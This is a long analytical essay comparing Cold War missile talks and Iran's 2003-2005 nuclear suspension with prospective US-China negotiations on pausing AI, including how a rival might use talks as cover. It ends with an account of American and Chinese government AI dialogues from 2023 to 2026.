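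Before the meeting, the allies argued about whether talks would end up stopping the missiles. American records in Burr's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (2009) show British diplomats worrying in October 1978 that arms control would give governments an excuse not to deploy. An American paper of April 1979 warned that some allies might make deployment depend on the outcome of negotiations. These were fears of a one-sided slowdown, and two allies soon gave grounds for them. Denmark proposed delaying the decision for six months while NATO demanded a Soviet freeze. The Dutch proposed producing a limited number of missiles and deciding whether to deploy them after reviewing the results of arms control. David Aaron, representing the White House, replied that the administration could not ask Congress for money to build missiles without a decision to deploy them. NATO therefore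 committed itself to deployment at the outset.

West Germany feared political isolation and refused to be the only country on the continent to take new missiles. The final plan spread them across West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. But Belgium would accept its share after six months if the talks had made no progress, and the Dutch put off their decision for two years.

NATO planners wanted enough missiles to give Moscow a reason to negotiate. They stayed far below the 3,900 Soviet warheads they expected by the mid-1980s, because matching that force might have suggested that a nuclear war could stay limited to Europe.

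The offer to talk helped the governments that wanted the missiles. State Department officials wrote in 1978 that West Germany needed arms control as a "cover" for supporting deployment. The side that was arming used the talks to make its weapons acceptable to its own voters, whereas opponents of AI talks usually expect the rival to gain cover.

*The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, by the historian Andreas Lutsch, describes a paradox in the allied governments' position. They had formally concluded that they needed new missiles, and one of their preparatory reports called arms control a complement to the missiles and "not a substitute". Yet they lacked the political will to rule out an agreement that left them without any. The threat to deploy was credible largely because the governments making it wanted to carry it out. By Min's definition, any government that wanted the missiles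 regardless of what the Soviets offered was negotiating insincerely.

### The zero option and Brezhnev's moratorium

For almost two years the Soviet Union refused to discuss these missiles unless NATO revoked its decision. Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, began by reviewing arms control policy. Meanwhile a movement against the missiles grew in Europe, and Americans campaigned for a freeze on all nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service (1982) judged that these campaigns had played a significant part in moving the administration from reviewing policy to negotiating. British Defence Secretary John Nott told Parliament that NATO defense ministers had repeated in October 1981, shortly before the talks began in Geneva, that they would go ahead with both tracks (Hansard, 1981).

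In *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, Reagan (1981) offered on November 18 to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. The offer, which became known as the zero option, would have traded missiles that had not yet arrived for missiles already in the field. Many Western specialists thought it unrealistic, and the Soviets declined it. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1981) noted on the evening of the offer that the Soviet news agency Tass was "screaming bloody murder".

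Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a rival offer in March 1982. He announced that the Soviet Union would deploy no more SS-20s in its European territory if NATO stopped preparing its own missiles. The White House replied the same day that the unilateral moratorium was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium" (Reagan Library, 1982). The offer depended on NATO's restraint, and it left the Soviets free to add missiles east of the Urals, from where an SS-20 could still reach Western Europe.

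Critics objected mainly to the numbers. By the American count, the Soviets had 300 SS-20s with 900 warheads. NATO had no comparable missiles in Europe and was more than a year from deploying its first. A halt on that day would have preserved that gap, and the Soviets would have given up only further additions to a force already larger than NATO had expected in 1979.

In August 1979 Arva Floyd, an intelligence analyst at the State Department, correctly predicted that Moscow would open with a simple proposal such as a freeze. He thought it would want to protect the SS-20 program, rally West European opposition, and prevent or at least delay NATO's deployment. He also believed Soviet planners saw the SS-20 as part of their homeland's defense, and he did not regard it as a blackmail weapon himself. The Soviets may therefore have thought a freeze was fair. But a government that is ahead has a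 reason to propose a pause whether or not it is sincere, so others cannot judge its sincerity from the proposal alone.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the Soviets had stopped. Papers Past's *SS20 spread 'halted'*, a newspaper report from March 1982, quotes a Soviet official saying that his country had deployed no SS-20s on European soil since November. American Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed that the Soviets were adding a new missile every five days. Both could have been right if the new missiles were going to Asia. Later that year, *The Hard Truths of the Brezhnev Legacy*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American institute hostile to Moscow, claimed that deployment had continued despite the freeze. The halt had a geographical exception and no inspectors, which left plenty of room for such disputes.

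The West rejected the pause and stayed in the talks. The March statement referred to the zero option, already proposed in Geneva, and promised to continue on both tracks. In May, Brezhnev proposed freezing long-range nuclear arms as soon as separate talks on them opened. The White House welcomed his willingness to negotiate but refused the freeze, because it would preserve the Soviet lead and remove Moscow's reason to accept reductions (Reagan Library, 1982). Rusk had taken much the same position in 1961, when he refused another unpoliced test halt during negotiations.

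In July 1982, Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva. Their "walk in the woods" formula would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe. The Americans would give up the Pershing II, which the Soviets feared most, and the Soviets would freeze their SS-20s in Asia. Talking privately let the two men find terms far from their governments' public positions, but both governments rejected them.

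| Proposal | Soviet SS-20s | New American missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Zero option, 1981 | none | none |
| Brezhnev's offer, 1982 | those already deployed, plus any added in Asia | none |
| "Walk in the woods", 1982 | 75 launchers in Europe, 90 in Asia | 75 launchers for cruise missiles, no Pershing IIs |
| NATO's plan if talks failed | no limit | 572 |
| Treaty of 1987 | none | none |

### Deployment, a walkout and a treaty

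As the deadline approached without an agreement, the Soviets threatened to put their forces on a hair trigger if the American missiles arrived, and large protests continued in Western Europe. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who had done more than any other European leader to bring about the 1979 decision, lost the support of much of his party. His successor, Helmut Kohl, also backed deployment. In September 1983 British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, standing beside Reagan, said "Our nerve is being tested". According to the Reagan Library's *Meeting With Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher of the United Kingdom* (1983), she added that NATO could still deploy fewer missiles than planned if the Soviets negotiated seriously.

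The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common in England on November 14, 1983, a little ahead of the December date. The first Pershing IIs reached Mutlangen in West Germany on November 26. Two years of talks in Geneva had not delayed the deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out that month because NATO had carried out its threat, and the two sides did not resume negotiations until 1985.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and his first move was another moratorium. He halted deployment of the missiles aimed at Western Europe until November and made any extension depend on American restraint, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that April. Reagan refused, arguing that a freeze would lock in a ten-to-one Soviet advantage in warheads (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Agrees to Summit Talks*, 1985). The two leaders still agreed to meet.

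Over the next two years Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demands that had blocked agreement. The Soviets had wanted to count British and French nuclear weapons, which would have justified keeping many SS-20s, and Gorbachev gave up that demand in 1986. After he and Reagan failed to reach a deal at the Reykjavik summit that October, he also overrode his military and accepted intrusive inspections.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker 2021), the fullest recent assessment, by the middle of 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846, including 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles. The Soviet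 Union gave up more than twice as many because it had more to begin with and both sides had to go to zero. The treaty removed only 3 or 4 percent of the two arsenals. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and each side could keep the warheads from the missiles it destroyed.

### Whether the threat or Gorbachev produced the treaty

One common account credits the missiles with producing the treaty. Nelson and Anderson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, attribute it to American and NATO deterrence and diplomacy, which they believe brought Moscow to the negotiating table. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Gorbachev's memoirs, where he wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". A Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in less than 15 minutes, and the Soviets had no defense against it.

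The timing does not fit well with the account that the missiles were enough to bring about an agreement. The Soviet Union left the talks when they arrived, and neither Yuri Andropov nor Konstantin Chernenko, the leaders between Brezhnev and Gorbachev, offered acceptable terms.

The rival explanation is that the treaty came from a change in Soviet nuclear thinking. In a chapter of the volume by Gassert and colleagues, Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton trace this change to the mid-1970s, when military planners began to see that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out their advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev's rise gave these reformers the upper hand. He thought the arms race was dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. By early 1987 his experts had also told him that Reagan's planned missile shield, which had obstructed a deal at Reykjavik, was not technically feasible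 for the foreseeable future. Savranskaya and Blanton even suggest that the 1979 decision, together with worsening relations, had left Soviet planners less room for new thinking. If they are right, the threat may have delayed the change that produced the treaty.

American politics also mattered. Gassert and colleagues write that Reagan genuinely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and badly needed a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. They conclude that the reversal between 1983 and 1987 would have been impossible if Reagan and Gorbachev had not learned to trust each other.

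The evidence suggests that Gorbachev's change of policy and the American missiles together explain the 1987 agreement better than either does alone. The change of policy explains why Moscow accepted in 1987 what it had refused in 1981, and the missiles help to explain the terms. Gorbachev's own first offer would have preserved most of the Soviet lead, and without missiles of its own in Europe, NATO would have had little to trade for the SS-20s. He might eventually have scrapped them anyway, since he later called their deployment "an unforgivable adventure", but nobody can show that he would have.

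The early talks produced no agreement, but they also contributed by putting the zero option on the record, and in 1987 NATO found that it could not easily take it back. Thatcher disliked an outcome that left Europe facing larger Soviet conventional forces without these missiles, and the prospect of a treaty nearly split Kohl's government. In February 1987 British Foreign Secretary Geoffrey Howe told his West German counterpart that he had reservations about zero, but that the allies could not reject it while their 1979 decision stood. NATO had publicly stated its conditions for stopping, and this bound governments that would have preferred to keep the missiles. That is encouraging for supporters of AI talks, but it is also a reason not to publish conditions in the belief that the rival will never meet them.

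### How the treaty ended

The INF Treaty lasted more than 30 years, but inspections under it ended in 2001. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Russia secretly began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008 and put it into service in 2017. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty. Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was 490 kilometers, just below the range the treaty banned, though American intelligence had reported longer flights. NATO's secretary general said only that the allies thought a violation was "the most plausible assessment".

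President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it left on August 2, 2019. The stated reason was Russia's conduct, but Gassert and colleagues also point out that the treaty bound only two countries, leaving China free to build the missiles that both had given up. Commercial AI has even more parties that a two-country agreement could leave out.

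### What an AI version would need

To copy NATO, the United States would need to threaten a step that China fears and that it could choose not to take. The Pershing II met both requirements. A threat to keep building stronger AI models would be weaker, because China already expects American companies to do that. The government would need to threaten something beyond the companies' existing plans, such as a very large government training project. Some people would threaten China's trade or chip supply instead. The step also has to be worse for the rival than for the country taking it. Someone who believes that more capable AI could kill everyone can't credibly threaten to build it faster, so the threat would have to come from officials who think the danger is smaller or more manageable.

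The date would be harder to choose than it was for NATO. Missiles took years to build, so the ministers could set a deadline four years away without making their proposal obsolete, but AI models change within months. A deadline for opening a new data center might work better, since construction is slow and visible, and a government can commit the money and site in advance, as NATO did.

American companies would probably keep building AI without any order from Washington, so China would have little reason to doubt that threat. It would have more reason to doubt that Washington could hold them back if China met the conditions. NATO governments controlled the missiles they had promised to cancel, but a president who made a similar promise about private companies' training runs would need legal authority to stop them, preferably before making the offer to Beijing.

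Brezhnev's offer would also give China a reason for suspicion. If the United States proposes a mutual pause while it leads, Beijing can object, as Reagan did in 1982, that stopping now would preserve the other side's lead. Reagan's counteroffer required the side that was ahead to give up more. To meet the same objection, an American proposal might have to set its limit below what American companies can already do.

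## Iran and the European powers, 2003 to 2005, talks used to gain time

Brezhnev's 1982 freeze would have left the Soviet Union free to add missiles in Asia. The gap in the freeze that Iran accepted in October 2003 was technical rather than geographical. Iran stopped enriching uranium while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, but meanwhile finished the plant that would supply its enrichment machines. In an unusually open speech that he later published, Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, told Iranian officials how the talks had given Iran cover.

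Conversion turns yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, into a gas called uranium hexafluoride. Enrichment spins that gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs about 3.5 percent uranium-235 and a bomb about 90 percent, and a country that can enrich to the lower level can also enrich to the higher one. Iran's conversion plant was at Isfahan and its enrichment plants were at Natanz.

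### What the two agreements covered

In 2002 an exile group revealed two secret Iranian nuclear sites. In September 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, passed a resolution that left Iran close to referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States had also just occupied neighboring Iraq. Rouhani invited the three European foreign ministers to Tehran.

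In the Tehran Declaration of October 2003, Iran promised to disclose its past nuclear work, give inspectors wider access and suspend enrichment. In his speech *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani 2005), Rouhani said that the Europeans promised in return to resist American pressure for a referral, and that they kept that promise at the board's November meeting. He also claimed that Iran's leaders had already decided to take the steps they had promised, even without a deal.

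The two sides soon disagreed about what Iran had suspended. On November 10 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop all activities at Natanz, produce no feed material for enrichment and import no enrichment equipment. Installing machinery at Isfahan broke none of these promises, but running it was harder to defend. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) records that Iran began testing Isfahan's production lines in March 2004 and by June had made 40 to 45 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the feed material for enrichment. In August it began a larger test with 37 tons of yellowcake.

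In February 2004 Iran offered further restraint, but in June it withdrew the offer and went back to making and assembling centrifuges. Rouhani blamed the Europeans for failing to get Iran's case off the board's agenda that month, as they had promised. MEMRI, an American institute that translates Middle Eastern media, blames Iranian violations for that failure. In September the board complained that the suspension had fallen well short of what the IAEA understood Iran had promised, and threatened referral if Iran did not stop all enrichment activity by late November.

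The Paris Agreement of November 15, 2004, extended Iran's suspension to all enrichment-related work, specifically including "all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation", as quoted in a later summary by the three governments and the European Union (E3/EU, 2005). In return, the Europeans would resume trade talks and support Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization, according to the text in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*.

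The halt took effect on November 22. Iran tried to exempt 20 centrifuges but backed down. The board then decided not to refer Iran's past violations to the Security Council, as Kerr explains in *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*.

The agreement did not settle the main question, whether Iran would give up enrichment permanently. The Europeans wanted to make the suspension permanent, but it bound Iran only while the talks lasted (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment*). Rouhani told Iranian television in December that the most important part of the agreement was Europe's acceptance, in principle, that Iran could make its own nuclear fuel (MEMRI, *Secretary of the Iranian National Security Council, Hasan Rouhani*, 2004).

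### Rouhani's account of the cover

Rouhani gave the speech to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, Iran's highest body for policy on culture, education and research, with President Mohammad Khatami present. The text appeared on September 30, 2005, in Rahbord, a journal that Rouhani edited. It gives no date for the speech, and which agreement he was describing depends on that date.

The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words* dates the speech to mid-2005. Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, uses the dates Rouhani mentions to place it between mid-October and mid-November 2004. Kane is almost certainly right, because Rouhani closed by telling his listeners to get ready to break their fast, which suggests Ramadan. In 2005, Ramadan began after the speech had appeared in print. Rouhani was therefore describing the year after the Tehran Declaration, before the Paris Agreement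 stopped work at Isfahan.

In the best-known passage, he said that Iran had been installing equipment at Isfahan while it talked to the Europeans in Tehran. "By creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work in Isfahan," he added. He also said that Iran had suspended only activities in which it had no technical problems, and that it had gone from about 150 centrifuges to about 500 and could make 1,000 if it chose.

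Rouhani said that even if the talks achieved nothing, they would delay referral to the UN Security Council by about a year. Iran could use that year to work on the technology, settle its legal problems with the IAEA and prepare the public. He also hoped that once Iran could make its own nuclear fuel, other countries would have to accept it, as they had accepted Pakistan's bomb.

The Washington Times (2006) reported the speech as a boast about duping the Europeans, and Kane concludes that Iran used the calm of the negotiations as a smokescreen. The passage on Isfahan supports both accounts, but Rouhani also had a reason to exaggerate, because he was defending the suspension to officials who might think he had given too much away. One of them had suggested that Iran should have done everything in secret. The same speech also shows that he wanted a deal. He called an agreement that let Iran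 make its own fuel "very desirable" and thought both sides might settle for less than they wanted. Rouhani hoped for an agreement on his terms but saw value in delay if he could not get one. Iklé expected most governments to have such a mixture of purposes.

Rouhani did not take any of this back when he ran for president in 2013. Accused of having stopped the nuclear program, he replied that his team had mastered the technology. Tull and Stricker (2013), in *Can Rouhani Deliver a Nuclear Deal?*, quote him as saying that Iran had 150 centrifuges when he took over the negotiations and about 1,700 ready when he left in 2005. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a full halt on assembly from November 2004, unless Iran assembled most of the centrifuges just before the halt or he counted them differently. Daily Alert quotes him as saying of the promised full suspension, "We did not let that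 happen!" He said Iran had suspended only ten centrifuges at Natanz.

After winning the election, Rouhani instead told reporters that France and Germany had agreed to a deal in 2005 that could have led to a final settlement, but that American pressure had kept Britain from agreeing. Some Western diplomats who had dealt with him also thought a deal had been close, and they told the United States Studies Centre that he had been reliable and kept his word.

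### What the suspension stopped

The IAEA's inspectors are a more reliable source than a candidate defending his record, and they found that Iran had stopped more than ten centrifuges. Iran had fed gas into its first centrifuge at the Natanz pilot plant in June 2003, and by October it was finishing a cascade, or linked group, of 164. It shut the cascade down in November. The machines were still idle when inspectors visited on October 11, 2004, and Iran had not fed in any more gas. Iran had also planned a larger plant at Natanz for more than 50,000 centrifuges, and had intended to start installing them in early 2005.

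Iran restarted the Isfahan plant first, announcing its decision on August 1, 2005, feeding in yellowcake from August 8 and removing the inspectors' seals on August 10, according to the IAEA (2005). It ended the enrichment suspension in January 2006 and started enriching again in February. On April 11 the new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, announced that Iran had enriched uranium to 3.5 percent. Rouhani had predicted that this would take only a few months. Between September and April, Isfahan had produced 110 tons of uranium hexafluoride, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it to weapons grade, according to Kane.

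Enrichment at Natanz stopped for about 27 months and conversion at Isfahan for less than nine. Iran had imported a ton of uranium hexafluoride in 1991, but it needed Isfahan to enrich on a large scale. Pausing one step delays the result only for as long as the pause continues after the step it depends on is ready. If Isfahan needed about a year from November 2003, as Rouhani's speech suggests, the halt at Natanz delayed large-scale enrichment by roughly 15 months. This rough estimate leaves out the time engineers lost for learning to run a cascade, which Rouhani had reason to play down.

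The talks also gave the inspectors information and access. In October 2003 Iran admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium with lasers. From December it generally let inspectors into its sites on time, although it had not ratified the agreement that gave them wider access. The inspectors still faced restrictions, and in November 2004 they were waiting for permission to visit the military site at Parchin. If Rouhani told the truth about his government's earlier decision, Iran would have disclosed much of this without the Europeans, but the threat of referral had still pushed it to do so.

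### Whether the talks or their failure cost more

In the spring of 2005 Iranian negotiators offered to expand enrichment in stages, installing and testing 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz before moving to industrial production, with inspections and other guarantees. The Europeans did not accept, because they wanted Iran to give up making its own nuclear fuel. They presented their own long-term offer on August 5, four days after Iran announced that it would restart the Isfahan plant, and Iran rejected it.

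By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was running roughly half of them. Its second enrichment plant, at Fordow, had begun operating in December 2011. According to Pugwash (2025), Iran designed Fordow for up to 2,976 centrifuges and for enrichment of up to 20 percent, which is much closer to weapons grade than reactor fuel is.

The Jewish Press (2021) reports that Ali-Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, put the country's 2013 enrichment capacity at 13,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment output) a year. Each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges produces at most about one unit a year, so the 3,000 that Iran offered to install in 2005 would have had less than a quarter of the 2013 capacity.

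In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the three European governments, the United States, Russia and China that limited it to 5,060 enriching centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. That was more than the 3,000 Iran had proposed for its first stage in 2005, but the two limits are not directly comparable. Iran intended the first stage to lead to a much larger plant, whereas the 2015 agreement fixed the limit for a decade and also restricted Iran's stock of enriched uranium. A deal in 2005 might have collapsed when Iran wanted to move beyond 3,000.

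On this evidence, the failure of the talks hurt the Europeans more than the talks did. Even by Rouhani's figures, Iran added about 1,550 centrifuges during the talks and more than ten times as many in the following eight years. It also did not enrich uranium at Natanz while the talks lasted.

Opponents of the talks can reply that the early gains mattered most. If Iran had been referred to the Security Council in November 2003, it would have had 150 centrifuges and an unfinished conversion plant. But Iran's case reached the Council in 2006, and Iran kept expanding its nuclear program for years under the sanctions that followed. An earlier referral might have worked better, but the results of the later one give little reason to be confident of that. Sanctions did eventually matter. Rouhani said in 2013 that it was no use for one factory at Natanz to run while sanctions stopped hundreds of others.

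The 2015 agreement did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program either. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and American and Israeli forces struck Iran in 2025 and 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* accepts that the strikes set the program back but argues that they cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb.

### How a narrow pause protects the work outside it

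Iran gained from the talks because it could keep working on what the agreement left out and because the talks delayed the penalty for its earlier violations. American and Soviet laboratories had likewise kept designing weapons during the test halt of 1958 to 1961. In Iran's case, the suspended work depended on the work Iran continued.

Iran's leaders had expected to face the Security Council in November 2003, and the talks put that off for more than two years. This cover was valuable, but Iran could not have kept it by talking alone. The board held back in November 2004 only after its inspectors had confirmed the suspension, and it referred Iran within weeks of the announcement in January 2006 that the suspension was over. Iran also could not use all the time it gained. Rouhani admitted that efforts to prepare the economy for sanctions had run into trouble, because "we cannot change the people's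 lives and the entire economy in six months".

For China, the nearest equivalent of Iran's referral to the UN Security Council would be new American export controls, including any that Washington delayed in 2026 for the sake of talks. China would gain most from such a delay if the agreed pause also left it free to work on whatever was holding it back.

A pause that banned only large training runs would still allow at least three such activities. Companies could keep producing chips and building chip factories. They could keep building data centers and power supplies, ready for a large run the day the pause ended. Their researchers could also keep improving algorithms in small experiments, so that a later run would need less computing power to reach the same level of ability.

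The delay formula shows why this would affect the two countries differently. Suppose an American company could start a large training run today, while a Chinese company needs nine more months to get enough chips. A one-year pause on large runs would delay the American company by twelve months and the Chinese company by three, even if neither cheated. The American company could use the year for research on algorithms, so it would not lose all of its lead, but the pause itself would favor the Chinese company.

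Negotiators could widen the pause, as the Europeans did in Paris when they added uranium conversion. That would be harder with AI, because chips and data centers also run ordinary software, and a ban on building them would hurt businesses unrelated to advanced AI. Research on algorithms would be harder still to include, since much of it needs only a few people and modest computers. A shorter pause would not fix the imbalance in the example, because the Chinese company would lose no time if the pause lasted nine months. Limiting the supply of new chips to both countries during the pause would do more to fix it, but China would have to accept a halt in the area where it most wants to catch up.

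## American and Chinese government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at five summits between November 2023 and November 2026, and their officials held separate talks in Geneva and New York. The two governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control, hold a regular dialogue on AI and warn each other of serious AI incidents. They did not negotiate a pause at any of these meetings or set limits on the models either country may train.

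The meetings still offer a direct test of the claim that talks give China cover. If talking to China makes Washington hold back, the effect should show in chip policy, because American officials argued for much of 2026 about whether to tighten export controls on chips while President Donald Trump was courting Xi Jinping.

| Meeting | Who took part | What they agreed on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
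| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | to start talks on AI risks | the form of an emergency channel |
| Geneva, May 2024 | officials of both governments | nothing reported | whether runaway AI was a real danger |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | to keep AI out of nuclear command and control | other military uses |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | to hold a government dialogue | its form and agenda |
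| New York, September 2026 | Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng | to coordinate, in principle | the details |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | a regular dialogue and an incident channel | which incidents to report, and who would run the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | to keep AI under human control; by the American account, to involve people in military decisions | what counts as involvement, and how to check it |

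### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. A May 2026 Los Angeles Times history of the talks describes this as the first high-level American and Chinese discussion of the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency hotline for AI, and the two governments sent officials to Geneva in May 2024 to begin work.

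The Americans brought a large delegation and had high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered two explanations. The first was that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The second was that they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would transform the world. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese officials therefore found talk of losing control of such a system abstract.

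These explanations have different implications for a pause. Officials who find the danger abstract may change their minds after a frightening demonstration, but those who suspect a trap will ask why the country in the lead wants to stop, and they will not learn the answer from more evidence of the danger. Sullivan may be right about both, but he was describing the other side's motives, and he had some interest in explaining why his own initiative had achieved so little.

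Biden and Xi did better in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". But the promise was easy to make, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide when to launch its missiles, and each would find it very hard to check whether the other had kept it.

By then Trump had won the presidential election. Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but he found them more laissez-faire and not particularly interested. Two years passed between the Geneva talks and the next agreement to hold a formal dialogue.

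### Beijing and Washington

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, the model alarmed both governments, whose officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to China in May. A senior American official said they had not yet decided how formal the channel would be.

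The two governments had little trust to build on. In April a White House office had accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its ability, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, told the newspaper that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

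Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, assessed the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit for the Council on Foreign Relations and found that Washington promoted its deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also used that phrase, but added that the relationship must rest on fairness and reciprocity. An American could read that condition as a demand for better terms of trade, while a Chinese official could read "strategic stability" as a reason for Washington to avoid new restrictions.

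CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to extend the trade-war truce, buy time and forestall new American tariffs and export controls. This is an outside interpretation of Chinese aims, and weaker evidence than Rouhani's own description of what Iran gained from its talks, but it shows that American analysts were already aware in May of the danger that talks could give a rival cover.

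Economic negotiators took up AI next. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, is mostly about trade, with a single sentence on AI at the end. Having the same people handle tariffs, chips and AI makes it easier to exchange concessions across these subjects, but harder to tell whether a concession on one was made in exchange for progress on another.

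Xi then came to Washington for a three-day visit. The White House announced the results late on September 25, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

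The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", whereas the White House said the two leaders had chosen "super intelligence" as the better term. The American name is misleading. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that would surpass people at everything, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The two governments had not begun to discuss a ban on superintelligence, though the name alone might suggest that they had.

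The agendas also differed in substance. Bessent expected the Americans to bring up pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary listed neither topic.

### Shenzhen and the plans for Miami

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange their best methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Bessent planned to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where Trump and Xi would hold their third meeting of the year.

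The presidents met on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The report mentions no result on testing methods or the incident channel, the subjects Bessent had stressed nine days earlier.

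China described the meeting in broader terms. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", the state-run Global Times (2026) reported. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government broadcaster VOA, adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

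Even Bessent's version is loose, because in a single sentence he spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which are very different commitments. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those were, he said the two had not gone into definitions, according to a Romanian report based on Reuters, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

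The simplest reading is that the presidents broadly agreed in conversation and Bessent described their agreement in more specific terms. A government that wanted to bind the other would have put it in writing. But Xi's words do show some movement since 2024, when his delegation in Geneva treated the loss of human control as a theoretical worry. He now named it as something for the two countries to prevent together. Xi gave up nothing by saying so, so the statement is little evidence of what China would concede.

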